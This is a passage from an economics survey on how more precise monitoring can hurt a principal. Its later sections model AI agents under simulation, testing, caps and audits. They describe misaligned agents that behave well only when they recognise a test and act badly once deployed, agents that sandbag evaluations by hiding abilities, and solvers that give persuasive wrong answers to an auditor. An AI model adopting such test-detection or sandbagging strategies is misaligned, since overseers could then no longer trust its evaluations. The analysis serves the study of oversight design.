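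Liu finds that the principal can do better or worse when she sees the official's effort than when she sees only his choice and its result. If she has seen him work that hard, she will keep him even if the reform fails, so the threat of dismissal weakens, as in Crémer's model. If she can't see his effort, she has to judge him by success, which is more common among supporters of reform, so he has a reason to work for it. She always does worst when she sees only whether he chose reform.

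## When a more precise test selects or motivates worse

Prat's experts and Liu's officials behave differently depending on which parts of their work the principal sees. Agents may also respond to how accurately she measures a single thing. A more precise test can hurt her only if it changes how they behave. An agent who faces a precise test can do just enough to pass it, and a poor agent who works to imitate a good one can be more confident that the imitation will succeed.

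### Just enough to pass

In *More monitoring can induce less effort*, Cowen and Glazer (1996) study a fixed prize, such as a promotion, that goes to an agent whose observed performance reaches a threshold. The agent does just enough to reach the threshold if the principal observes his performance perfectly, but he needs a margin of safety if she sees only a small part of it. In their example, a student who wants to be sure of passing an exam has to learn everything if there is only one question, but can pass by learning 70% of the material if there are many.

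The effect depends on the student. In an example not taken from the article, suppose learning a fraction m of the material takes him 50m² units of effort. With one random question he passes with probability m, and with a great many questions he passes if m is at least 0.7.

| Value of passing | Share learned for one question | Share learned for many questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 70% |
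| 20 | 20% | 0% |

With the long exam, the keenest student learns less, the middling one learns more, and the third gives up. Cowen and Glazer likewise find that perfect information always reduces the effort of an agent who would otherwise exceed the threshold, and can raise or lower the effort of others. Even when it raises effort, the principal may be worse off because she has to award the prize more often. This can be true even when she chooses the threshold herself.

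Imperfect information can also have this effect. Suppose a boss promotes a worker if at most a quarter of the reports she hears about him are bad. With three reports, a single bad one rules out promotion, but with four she allows one. If he shirks on 20% of his tasks instead of 10%, his chance of promotion falls by 22 percentage points with three reports and by only 13 with four.

The argument requires a prize that the principal cannot divide. Cowen and Glazer suggest why such prizes are common. If only the principal knows how well an agent did, she would understate his performance to save on a variable bonus, but she has no reason to lie about which candidate most deserves a promotion.

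They also suggest that firms may benefit from regularly bringing in new managers, because a new boss makes a worker with a good record prove himself again. A well-informed principal could get the same effect by observing the worker at a few random times a week and rewarding him only for what she saw then, but the worker would have to believe that she would ignore everything else she knew.

### Signals that tempt the principal to punish too often

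In Zhu's model, an extra stream of noisy information destroys a contract that was working. The principal becomes too harsh, whereas Crémer's becomes too lenient. Zhu explains the harm with two measures of a signal's quality.

Suppose a repairman can work, at a cost of c to himself, or shirk. The owner gets a bad signal with probability q0 if he shirks and q1 if he works. She can respond only with a punishment that costs him p and benefits nobody, such as ending a job that suits them both. He works if

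(q0 − q1) × p ≥ c

so the mildest punishment that makes him work is c/(q0 − q1). But a repairman who works still gets a bad signal with probability q1. The expected waste is therefore

q1 × p = c × q1/(q0 − q1)

Zhu calls q0 − q1 the signal's incentive power, because a milder punishment is enough when the difference is larger. The signal's statistical power is 1 − q1, the probability that a repairman who works gets a good signal.

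Suppose the owner has an alarm with q0 = 0.2 and q1 = 0.01. She needs a punishment of 5.3c, but she rarely imposes it on a repairman who worked, so the waste is only 0.05c. A vibration meter with q0 = 0.9 and q1 = 0.3 has more incentive power and less statistical power. The punishment can be as low as 1.7c, but three in ten repairmen who worked will suffer it, so the waste is 0.5c.

If she has both devices and their errors are independent, the waste depends on how she combines them:

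| When she punishes | q0 | q1 | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is bad | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05c |
| Both signals are bad | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.02c |
| Either signal is bad | 0.92 | 0.307 | 0.50c |

If she could commit, she would punish only when both signals are bad, and the meter would reduce the waste. But once the contract has fixed the punishment, she can get more work out of him by punishing when either signal is bad. The difference between q0 and q1 is then 0.61 instead of 0.18, so he works harder if he can vary his effort.

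The repairman foresees this when he signs. Suppose his work is worth 1.3c to the owner. With the alarm alone, they have a surplus of about 0.25c to share. With the meter as well, the waste of 0.5c is more than the 0.3c his work adds, so they agree on a contract without punishment and he shirks. She can't persuade him by promising to ignore the meter, because only she sees the signals and nobody could tell which one led her to punish him. Bonuses for good readings wouldn't help either, since she could deny having seen them.

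In Zhu's full model, the added signal is a measure of performance that ticks up or down at every moment. In one ten-thousandth of a period, full effort might reduce the probability of an alarm from 0.0001 to zero and the probability of a downward tick from 0.5 to 0.495. The ticks then have 50 times as much incentive power as the alarm, but about half of them are downward however hard the agent works. Zhu (2024), in *Better monitoring …Worse outcome?*, relates the argument to technologies that let firms collect more data about workers and use much of it at their own discretion.

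The result depends on an assumption about how an indifferent principal behaves. She will report her private signals honestly only if she gains nothing by failing the agent instead of passing him. Under the usual definition of equilibrium, she could then follow the lenient rule. Zhu notes that better monitoring never hurts in earlier models of this kind. He rules out equilibria in which she follows the lenient rule by arguing that she will settle each day on the rule that gets the most effort that day. A principal who valued a reputation for leniency might not do so.

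Checking less often helps if the principal sees only the total since the last check, because a low total is much better evidence of shirking than a single downward tick. Suppose the agent either works for the whole time between checks or not at all. If she checks every tick and punishes him whenever the result suggests shirking, the waste is 99 times the cost of his effort. It falls to 0.8 times that cost if she checks once a period, and to 0.08 times if she checks every nine periods. But a more distant dismissal worries him less, and Zhu finds that the best interval is therefore neither very short nor very long.

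Recording every tick and reviewing them later does not help the principal. On the day she looks, she can influence only that day's effort, so she bases her decision on that day's tick and ignores the rest. The agent expects this and shirks on all the other days. In many models of repeated games, where all players see the same signals, delaying the information does help.

### Approval tests that attract imitators

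A test may be meant to select agents instead of motivating them. In the model of Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, an applicant wants a principal's approval, which is worth 1 to him. His type θ is his private information, and effort e costs him e/θ, so higher types find effort easier. The effort itself produces nothing of value to her. She sees a score

s = e + ε/ρ

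where ε is random noise and ρ is the precision of the test. She approves him if his score exceeds a standard τ.

With a more precise test, applicants who make no effort pass by luck less often, and applicants who make an effort fail by bad luck less often. Effort also becomes less risky, so some weaker applicants, whom the principal would rather reject, begin to make an effort.

The table gives results calculated from Si and Zhou's equations for one of their examples. Types are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving type θ is worth θ − 11 to the principal, so she wants to approve only types above 11. The noise follows a two-sided exponential distribution.

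| Precision (ρ) | Lowest type that makes an effort | Good applicants rejected | Bad applicants approved | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 11.0 | 24% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 0.37 | 10.0 | 21% | 19% | 0.46 |
| 0.57 | 8.5 | 14% | 36% | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 7.9 | 8% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 7.8 | 0% | 54% | 0.28 |

More precision helps at first, because the applicants who start to make an effort are only slightly worse than the ones the principal wants. At high precision, luck already hardly matters, so reducing it further gains little. But each applicant who starts to make an effort goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval, and these applicants are now much worse than the ones she wants.

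With unlimited precision, the principal would get the highest possible payoff, 0.80, if she could keep to a standard of 11. Type θ will make at most θ units of effort for an approval worth 1, so only types above 11 would meet it. But she wouldn't keep to it, because if only good applicants tried, anyone who fell just short would almost certainly be a good applicant with bad luck, and she would want to approve him too. Weaker applicants expect this leniency and start to try. The standard settles at about 7.8, where approving applicants who narrowly miss it gains her nothing on average.

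Si and Zhou prove that the harm disappears if the principal commits to a standard in advance. She sets a higher standard, only good types make an effort, and her payoff rises with precision. Committing to low precision helps less. If she chooses precision privately, she always picks the highest available, because once applicants have made their effort, a more precise score can only help her.

Competition between applicants can replace the principal's commitment to a decision rule. If two applicants compete for one place, she prefers the one with the better score whether she sets the rule before seeing the scores or decides afterward. A fixed quota of approvals may help in the same way.

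The harm also depends on the decision being all-or-nothing. In another example from Si and Zhou, the applicant's reward rises smoothly with his reputation. Greater precision makes every type try a little harder, but the scores still become more informative, and the principal never loses if she values knowing more about him. When she can only approve or reject him, greater precision may push a weak applicant straight from no effort to a lot of effort. In simulations, the harm persists when extra effort gets steadily harder.

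Si and Zhou suggest that this could be one reason universities have made admission tests optional. They also cite research that attributes the policy to social pressure on admissions, so the policy alone is weak evidence for their model.

### Signals that agents can inflate over time

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar effect when the principal watches an agent for a long time. In the paper's model, an investor funds a startup that knows whether its business is viable. An unviable startup can spend money to make its reported growth look like that of a viable one. The investor sees this growth with some noise and occasionally gets a chance to withdraw.

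Suppose an unviable startup gets u + c a year from the funding and has to spend c of it to inflate its reports fully. If the reports contain almost no noise and it doesn't inflate them, the investor recognises it at once and leaves at the next opportunity. When such opportunities arise λ times a year on average and the startup's discount rate is r, honesty is worth as much to it as a permanent income of (u + c) × r/(r + λ). Inflating the reports can keep the funding going and leaves it u a year. It therefore prefers to inflate them if

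λ > r × c/u

If u equals c and the discount rate is 10%, this holds whenever the investor gets chances to leave more often than once every ten years.

When the condition holds, the investor does best with reports of intermediate precision. Reports that are pure noise contain no information. If they are almost free of noise, unviable startups imitate viable ones so thoroughly that what she learns never changes her decision. When opportunities to leave are rarer than the condition requires, greater precision eventually brings her close to full information. An investor who is slow to act may therefore learn more, because startups have less reason to deceive her.

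The model also predicts that an unviable startup inflates its reports most when the investor is close to withdrawing. Ekmekci and colleagues point to Luckin Coffee, which reported a 470% rise in items sold in late 2019, a few months before it admitted fabricating sales data. A few well-known failures cannot show how often a spike in performance comes before a collapse.

A principal who can commit to a testing plan can design it to discourage imitation. In one case in *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), she looks for failures as intensively as possible but allows passes only at the rate that leaves a bad agent indifferent between shirking and working hard. The longer she goes without seeing a failure, the more confident she becomes that the agent is good, but she still waits for a pass before hiring him.

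### Noise that keeps weak managers away

A principal who can't commit may also use noise to discourage weak applicants. In *Ignorance Is Bliss* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a firm hires a manager for a risky project and then privately receives a signal of whether the project will succeed. Only the manager knows his ability, the probability that a project succeeds under him. He is paid only for success, and supervising the project costs him c, so a weak manager would normally turn down the job. But if the signal is accurate enough for the firm to stop most projects that would fail, he can take the job and rely on the firm to spare him the cost of supervising a failure.

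Let k be the firm's investment and q the probability that the signal is wrong. The weakest manager who applies then has ability

θ₁ = q(k + c) / [(1 − q)(1 − k − c) + q(k + c)]

The table shows the results of their formulas when abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a success is worth 1, and k and c are both 0.24.

| Chance that the signal is wrong | Weakest manager who applies | Firm's expected profit |
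|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.48 | 0.130 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.113 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.119 |
| Almost 0% | Almost 0 | 0.130 |

Here more precision hurts the firm when the signal is poor and helps when it is already good, the reverse of Si and Zhou's model. With a poor signal, a small improvement attracts weaker managers but rarely improves the investment decision. In this example, a firm with no information does as well as one with almost perfect information.

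If the firm could commit, it could keep managers below 0.48 away by promising never to invest under them. Without commitment, it will want to invest under them if the signal is good. Feng and colleagues describe noise as a remedy, because a firm with a noisy signal will seldom invest under a weak manager. Their model matches the firm at random with one of the managers willing to take the job. A firm that could compare applicants' abilities directly would have less need for noise.

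### Better evidence for punishing the agent

More precise information can hurt the principal even with commitment if the agent also uses it to make his decision. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, study decisions such as a doctor's choice whether to perform a risky operation. The doctor has a test result, which others can verify later, and his own judgement, which they can't. The main danger is biased doctors, who want to operate whatever the evidence. A penalty for failed operations can deter them, but it may also discourage an unbiased doctor from operating when he rightly judges that he should, despite the test result.

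Suppose a successful operation is worth 1 to the patient and a failed one −1. An unbiased doctor shares these payoffs, while a biased one gains 1 from any operation. The prior probability that an operation succeeds is 9/13, and the doctor's judgement is right 75% of the time. When the test's accuracy is also around 75%, he should operate unless the test and his judgement are both negative. The principal imposes a penalty F on the doctor if an operation fails after a negative test.

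If the test is right 70% of the time, a penalty of at least 1.32 stops biased doctors from operating when both signals are negative. Unbiased doctors still follow a favourable judgement if the penalty is below 1.89. A penalty of 1.5 therefore gets every doctor to decide correctly.

If the test is right 80% of the time, deterring biased doctors takes a penalty of at least 1.19, but any penalty above 0.69 stops unbiased doctors from going against a negative test. No penalty can now achieve both aims. Failure is now more likely after a negative result, so both kinds of doctor expect to be penalized more often. The unbiased doctor also worries more about the failure itself, so his willingness to operate falls faster than the biased doctor's.

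The change comes at an accuracy of 75%. If 55% of doctors are unbiased and the principal commits to the best penalty in advance, the average benefit per patient falls from 0.51 to 0.47 as accuracy passes that point. The benefit is back to 0.51 at 80% and continues to rise. Kuvalekar and colleagues stress that the harm is local and that a large enough improvement in the test raises welfare. In their main model, improving the doctor's judgement never lowers welfare, because it makes him more confident when he should operate and more cautious when he shouldn't.

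This is consistent with the argument that a committed principal can ignore free information. She can ignore the better test when she sets penalties, but she cannot stop the doctor from taking it into account. If she alone saw the more accurate result, she could keep the old penalties and lose nothing.

The loss also depends on which rewards and penalties she can use. Suppose that, with the 80% test, she could add a reward worth 0.5 to the doctor for an operation that succeeds after a negative result, and set the penalty for failure at 1.4. Unbiased doctors would then follow a favourable judgement again, and biased doctors would still not operate when both signals were negative. Courts, however, can penalise a doctor for a failed operation but don't reward successful ones.

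## Formal models of AI agents that can be simulated, tested or read

In all the models so far, the principal learns about an agent from scores, results and reports. If the agent is an AI system, she may also be able to simulate it by running a copy to see what it does before she deals with the original. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then makes her best reply, so she cannot commit in advance to any other reply.

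### When simulation creates trust

A saver has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and the company share equally. But the company may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. She cannot tell whether it has, so she turns the offer down and neither side gains anything.

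The company then shares part of the assistant's source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to simulate it. If she always did so, the company would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, the company would take the money. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. Let d be the probability that the company defects. In thousands of dollars, the saver is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating first if

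25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

so d is 7%. The company earns 25 by cooperating, and 150 by defecting against a saver who trusts it blindly. To keep it indifferent, she trusts blindly one sixth of the time and simulates the rest of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

If simulation costs c instead of 7, the company defects with probability c/100 and the saver gains 25 − 1.25c, so once the cost is below $20,000, she benefits from any further fall. She still simulates with probability five sixths, because that probability depends only on what the company stands to gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. But the equilibrium in which the company defects and the saver stays away also remains, so simulation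 doesn't guarantee trust.

### When a principal is better off unable to simulate

The next game has the following payoffs, with the user's first and the AI agent's second:

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| User plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| User plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent earns more from L whatever the user does, so it plays L. The user's best reply is D, which gives her a payoff of 2 and the agent a payoff of 1. This is the only equilibrium without simulation.

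Now suppose she can simulate the agent for free, and it expects her to. If it plays L, she will find out and play D, and it will get 1. If it plays R, she will find out and play U, and it will get 2. It therefore plays R, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1. Simulation lets the agent commit to a move, which it couldn't do before, because she now sees its choice before making her own.

She would gain by promising to play D without simulating, but the agent has no reason to believe her. Once it has chosen R, D gives her 0 and U gives her 1. If simulation is free, the old equilibrium still exists, because an agent that expects D will play L, which leaves her nothing to gain by simulating. That equilibrium would disappear if someone paid her to simulate. A small simulation cost doesn't protect her either, since for any cost c below 2/3 there is an equilibrium in which she simulates half the time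 and ends up with 1 − c/2.

The principal can lose only if she and the agent have some common interest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that being able to simulate the agent never hurts her in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. It can hurt her in bargaining games such as Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. If someone pays her to simulate, the agent can commit to standing firm and let her discover this, which removes the equilibrium that is best for her. Whether she ends up worse off depends on which equilibrium they would otherwise have reached.

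### Agents that need to keep a secret

Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose a principal proposes a joint business that would earn her and the agent 100 each. The agent will keep the profit in an account with a four-letter password. If the principal guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and the agent with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try to guess, and the business goes ahead.

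If she can simulate the agent's choice of password for less than 100, she will simulate it and take the money. The agent expects this and turns the proposal down, so each side loses 100. She would break any promise not to use what she learned, like the machine owner who could see that a repairman had paid to become faster.

Simulation does harm here because it reveals the password as well as the agent's willingness to cooperate. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) analyse a weaker kind of simulation. The agent has a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict, so she learns only the probability of each action. A password that the agent draws at random stays secret, and the joint business can still go ahead. They prove that in some games, both sides can gain from this weaker simulation but not from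 perfect simulation.

In the trust game, however, unpredictability removes the benefit. In the 2024 version, cooperation earns each side 20 and a defection costs the saver 100. She gains by trusting an assistant that cooperates with probability p if

20p − 100(1 − p) > 0

or p is above 5/6. The company has no reason to go much higher than this, because a saver who has already paid for the simulation will trust the assistant anyway. But then she never earns back what she paid. She therefore doesn't simulate, the company has no reason to be honest, and she stays away.

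She can avoid this if she has a middle option. Suppose she can partially trust the assistant without it being able to tell. Each side then gains 10 if the assistant cooperates, and she loses only 25 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the assistant cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust is worth 5.9 to her, which can make simulating worthwhile. If simulating reduces her payoff by 2, the equilibrium gives her about 3.4 and the company about 17.2. In 8% of cases, the company still submits an assistant that always defects.

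If simulation is free, unpredictability also makes the user worse off in the game with L and R. The agent can play L just under a third of the time without making her switch from U to D. Her payoff is then about 2/3 instead of 1.

### Tests that look like the real task

The models so far assume that the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality. Kovařík and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their approach, along with the danger that the other side supplies fake source code or changes it later. An agent whose aims conflict with the principal's would gain by behaving well when it recognised a test and pursuing its own aims otherwise. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests.

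Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a principal can achieve if she makes tests look exactly like the real task and erases the agent's memory after each one. The agent knows how many tests there are, but never whether it is in one. It must therefore choose the good action with the same probability q every time.

If the principal deploys the agent, a good action is worth G to her and a bad one is worth −1. An aligned agent shares these payoffs. A misaligned one gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If she doesn't deploy the agent, everyone gets 0. She has no other way to reward or punish the agent.

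Suppose she deploys only agents that choose the good action in all N tests. A misaligned agent then expects

q^N × [R(1 − q) − q]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what deployment is worth to it. Its best choice is

q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R is 2, a single test leads the misaligned agent to choose the good action a third of the time, so it passes with probability 1/3. With ten tests, it chooses the good action 61% of the time but passes all ten with a probability of only 0.7%. Extra tests make it imitate an aligned agent more closely but pass less often, whereas in Si and Zhou's model a more precise score helped weak applicants to imitate good ones. The misaligned agent never chooses the good action more than R/(R + 1) of the time (two thirds here), however many tests there are, because above that rate deployment would have negative value for it. With enough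 tests, the principal detects almost every misaligned agent, which Chen and colleagues call screening.

The tests can also discipline a misaligned agent, making it behave better after deployment. Suppose G is 2 as well. A misaligned agent that chooses the good action two thirds of the time is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 = 1 to the principal, so she would rather use it than reject it. She can commit to deploying any agent that does well in at least slightly less than two thirds of a large number of tests. A misaligned agent will then aim to do slightly better than this standard, and she will deploy nearly all agents of both types. Disciplining is better than screening if R is greater than 1/G.

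If half of all agents are misaligned, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give the following limits on her average payoff:

| | She can commit | She cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forgets earlier tasks | 1.5 | 1 |
| Agent remembers earlier tasks | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A principal who deployed every agent untested would also get 0.5, while one who knew each agent's type and deployed only the aligned ones would get 1.

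If the principal cannot commit and the agent forgets, she needs only one test. Misaligned agents choose the good action a third of the time, and she deploys any agent that passes. Deploying a misaligned agent is then worth 0 to her, so her whole payoff comes from the aligned ones. She cannot get misaligned agents to behave better. If they did, she would gain by deploying even an agent that had failed, so her threat to reject it would not be credible, just like a threat to dismiss a repairman known to be competent.

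If she can commit, she does better by testing agents than by learning every agent's type and rejecting the misaligned ones. But inspection wouldn't harm her if she could keep the same tests and standard after learning the types. The extra 0.5 comes from her ability to commit and her willingness to use misaligned agents, so she doesn't need to be ignorant of their motives to get it.

If the agent remembers earlier tasks, the principal can keep it uncertain by varying the number of tests. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The first task may be real, and a misaligned agent does best to choose the bad action at once. The principal catches it unless she drew zero tests, which has a probability of 1%. To discipline the agent instead of catching it, she makes the chance that a task is real rise over time, so that the agent behaves well until the last possible task.

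Both plans fail if the principal can't commit to them. An agent that reaches the last possible task knows that the task is real, and a misaligned one will choose the bad action. Good conduct until then has not lowered the principal's estimate of how likely the agent is to be misaligned. If she wouldn't have deployed it untested, she won't deploy it now, even if her random draw requires it. The tests are therefore useless to her. Chen and colleagues point out that forgetful agents require a much milder commitment. The principal only has to reject some agents that would be worth deploying, whereas with agents that remember, she has to deploy some that she expects to do harm.

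Screening still works if the agent picks up clues about where it is, provided that every clue also keeps turning up in tests. There must be at least one clue after which a misaligned agent often chooses the bad action, and with enough tests that clue will come up. This no longer holds if some clue appears only in real use. The principal must also be able to recognise a bad action in a test, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a long business plan. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because the principal can get a misaligned agent to behave perfectly, with or without commitment, if it would rather do the task properly than not be deployed at all.

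### Limiting an agent of unknown bias

A principal who cannot identify misaligned agents by testing them can still limit the harm they could do. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, do this by restricting what the AI system knows. Suppose a treatment helps 40% of patients, and the system receives an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains everyone who needs treatment, an aligned system will report this. A misaligned one could claim that two thirds of the larger group need it. That claim is consistent with the overall rate of 40%, so nobody can detect the lie, and doctors would treat the wrong 60% of patients. If few patients need the treatment and the attribute singles out only 1% of all patients, a misaligned system can cause at most 1% of patients to get treatment they don't need.

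*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a principal, called the designer, who restricts what an AI agent may do. The right action, such as the right amount to spend on a purchase, is a number θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The designer doesn't know θ, and her loss is the square of the distance between the action and θ. She sets a cap a, and the agent chooses θ + b or the cap, whichever is lower.

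Averaged over all values of θ, an agent with a bias no greater than the cap causes a loss of

ab² − (2/3)b³ + (1 − a)³/3

The first two terms reflect the bias, and the last is the loss when θ is above the cap. A looser cap increases the first term and reduces the last.

Suppose the designer knows only the distribution of biases that a training process produces. Let m be the average of b², which equals the square of the mean bias plus the square of the spread (the standard deviation). If no agent's bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best cap and the lowest loss are

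a* = 1 − √m

L* = m − (2/3)m^(3/2) − (2/3) × (average of b³)

The principal gains nothing by asking agents how biased they are and setting their caps accordingly. She would want tighter caps for more biased agents, so those agents would understate their bias to get looser caps.

Bergemann and colleagues call a small spread "interpretability". The word more commonly refers to methods for examining an AI system's internals to learn what it computes or aims at, and this difference affects what their result means. The table shows the loss when the mean bias is 0.4.

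| Bias of the agents | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability, and she can't tell which | 0.57 | 0.070 |
| Always 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability, and she sees which | 0.75 or 0.50 | 0.0625 |

Reducing the spread from 0.15 to 0 therefore raises the loss from 0.070 to 0.075. An agent with a bias of 0.25 makes good use of its freedom, while the cap limits the damage done by one with a bias of 0.55. If every agent has a bias of 0.40, the designer loses the benefit of the good ones. In the formula for a single agent, the loss rises ever faster with b up to half the cap and more and more slowly after that. If the biases are spread symmetrically around the mean, a slightly smaller spread therefore hurts if

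a* < 2 × (mean bias)

When the spread is already small, this means a mean bias above 1/3. If the mean bias is only 0.2, reducing the spread from 0.15 to 0 lowers the loss from 0.038 to 0.029.

Reducing the spread differs from observing the individual agent. An agent with a bias of 0.40 comes from a different training process, and the designer has learned nothing about the agents she had before. If she examined one of those with a perfect probe, she would find a bias of either 0.25 or 0.55. At 0.25 she would loosen the cap to 0.75. At 0.55 she would set it at 0.50, and the agent would choose 0.50 every time, leaving her no better off than without the agent. On average, the probe would lower her loss from 0.070 to 0.0625.

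Such a probe can't hurt her in this model, because she could keep the cap at 0.57 and the agent would behave as before. The result is therefore an argument against training that makes every agent equally mediocre, but it gives no reason to avoid examining existing agents.

Being able to set a cap also affects which training process a designer should choose. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which training can lower the agents' mean bias only by increasing its spread. A designer who gives her agents complete freedom would choose a mean of about 0.31 and a spread of 0.11, while one who can set a cap would accept a spread of 0.20 to bring the mean down to 0.28. They also find that reducing the spread is more valuable when the mean bias is lower, because the designer gives less biased agents more freedom.

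If the designer doesn't know what the agents can do, she can test them first and set the cap according to the result, as AI companies already make deployment depend on evaluations. An agent can hide an ability in such a test (called sandbagging), but it cannot fake one. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew every agent's ability and bias, because capable agents show their abilities to get looser caps. If more capable agents are more biased, she would want to give them tighter caps, so they would hide their abilities. The test is then useless, and she does best with a single cap.

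### Audits without a promise to audit

The designer in this model sets the cap in advance and keeps to it, but many principals decide only afterwards whether to check what an agent has done. In the dissertation *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Khalil (1991) worked out what happens if such a principal cannot commit to auditing.

A firm with low costs can claim high costs to get a higher payment. An audit reveals its true costs. If every firm were honest, the principal would have no reason to pay for audits, and if she never audited, every low-cost firm would lie. In equilibrium, she therefore audits at random and some firms lie. Economists call this an inspection game.

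Let g be what a low-cost firm gains by lying, a the cost of an audit, and p the penalty, which the principal receives. An honest firm breaks even under the best contract. If half of all firms have low costs, Khalil's formulas become

share of high-cost claims audited = g/(g + p)

share of low-cost firms that lie = a/(g + p − a)

The audit rate makes a low-cost firm indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the lying rate makes the principal indifferent about auditing. For example, if the gain from lying (g) is 2, the cost of an audit (a) is 1 and the penalty (p) is 4, the principal audits 33% of high-cost claims and 20% of low-cost firms lie. With the contract held fixed, raising the penalty to 9 reduces audits to 18% and lying to 10%. Halving the cost of an audit instead leaves the audit rate at 33% but reduces lying to 9%.

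Khalil finds that the principal audits more often than she would if she could commit, even though commitment would end lying. Firms believe that she will audit only if she has enough to gain from catching a liar. To raise this gain, she orders more from firms that claim high costs than she would if she knew their costs. But a larger order also makes lying more profitable, so she has to audit more to deter it.

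In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, both players are AI systems in training. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. The solver gains Ω from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and a check that catches it costs the solver P. The auditor receives C for catching a misaligned answer, and loses F for flagging a good one and k for every audit. The only equilibrium is a mixed one:

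share of good answers = (C − k)/(C + F)

share of answers audited = Ω/P

Each side's rate depends on the other side's rewards. If the penalty P rises, the solver gives fewer bad answers at first. The auditor then finds fewer of them and audits less, so bad answers increase again until auditing is just worthwhile. A higher penalty therefore eventually reduces the number of audits but does not change how often the solver gives bad answers. A lower audit cost makes auditing worthwhile at a lower rate of bad answers, so that rate has to fall before the auditor is indifferent again.

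The table applies these formulas to an example with Ω = 1, P = 4, C = 8, F = 2 and k = 2.

| Change | Good answers | Answers audited | Bad answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| Penalty doubled | 60% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Audit cost halved | 70% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Audits free | 80% | 25% | 15% |

Doubling the penalty makes matters worse because more of the bad answers go unaudited. Some bad answers remain even when audits are free, because the auditor still loses something when it flags a good answer.

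Harsher penalties reduce lying in Khalil's model because the principal, who does the auditing, also collects the penalty. A designer can get a similar effect by rewarding the auditor more for each bad answer it catches. In the example, doubling this reward raises the share of good answers from 60% to 78%.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a solver and an auditor in training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they let an algorithm adjust the rewards during training to keep the solver honest while audits remain rare. They tested this with two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, one writing code and the other checking it. Adjusting the rewards led to 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) than the best alternative they tried. On a separate set of programming problems, it led to 32% fewer than a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. It also kept the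 solver from declining nearly every question, as it had learned to do when trained alone. The experiment compares whole reward schemes, so it supports adjusting rewards during training more than the specific prediction about harsher penalties.

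## Laboratory experiments on control, revelation and transparency

In the formal models, monitoring changes an agent's behavior by changing what he can gain or hide. People may also resent being monitored, or infer something from it. Economists can test for these reactions in a laboratory, where they set the cost of effort and can ensure that the two sides have no future relationship to protect. They have also used laboratory experiments to test some of the strategic responses that the models predict, such as hiding one's ability.

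### When a minimum makes agents give less

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran the best-known of these experiments with students in Zurich and published it in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal he didn't know, who received two points for each one he gave. Before he chose, she could leave him free or force him to give at least a small minimum. They played once. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if forced, so a principal who expected selfishness would set the minimum.

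Different groups played with different minimums. The averages, rounded to whole points, were:

| Minimum available | Given to a principal who left the agent free | Given to a principal who set the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 |

Principals therefore earned more by trusting. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, who later extended the experiment, report in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements* (2020) that the difference is statistically significant for the minimums of 5 and 10 but not for 20.

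Agents responded very differently to a minimum. Selfish agents gave more because they had to, while most agents gave less than they would have given freely. The size of the minimum matters because a low one offends agents about as much as a high one but secures less from the selfish ones. Suppose one kind of agent gives 0 if free, and another gives 40, which would leave both sides with 80 points, but drops to the minimum if the principal sets one. With a minimum of 5, the principal gains 5 from each selfish agent and loses 35 from each offended one, so one offended agent cancels the gain from seven selfish ones. With a minimum of 10, one offended agent cancels the gain from three selfish ones, and with a minimum of 20, from only one.

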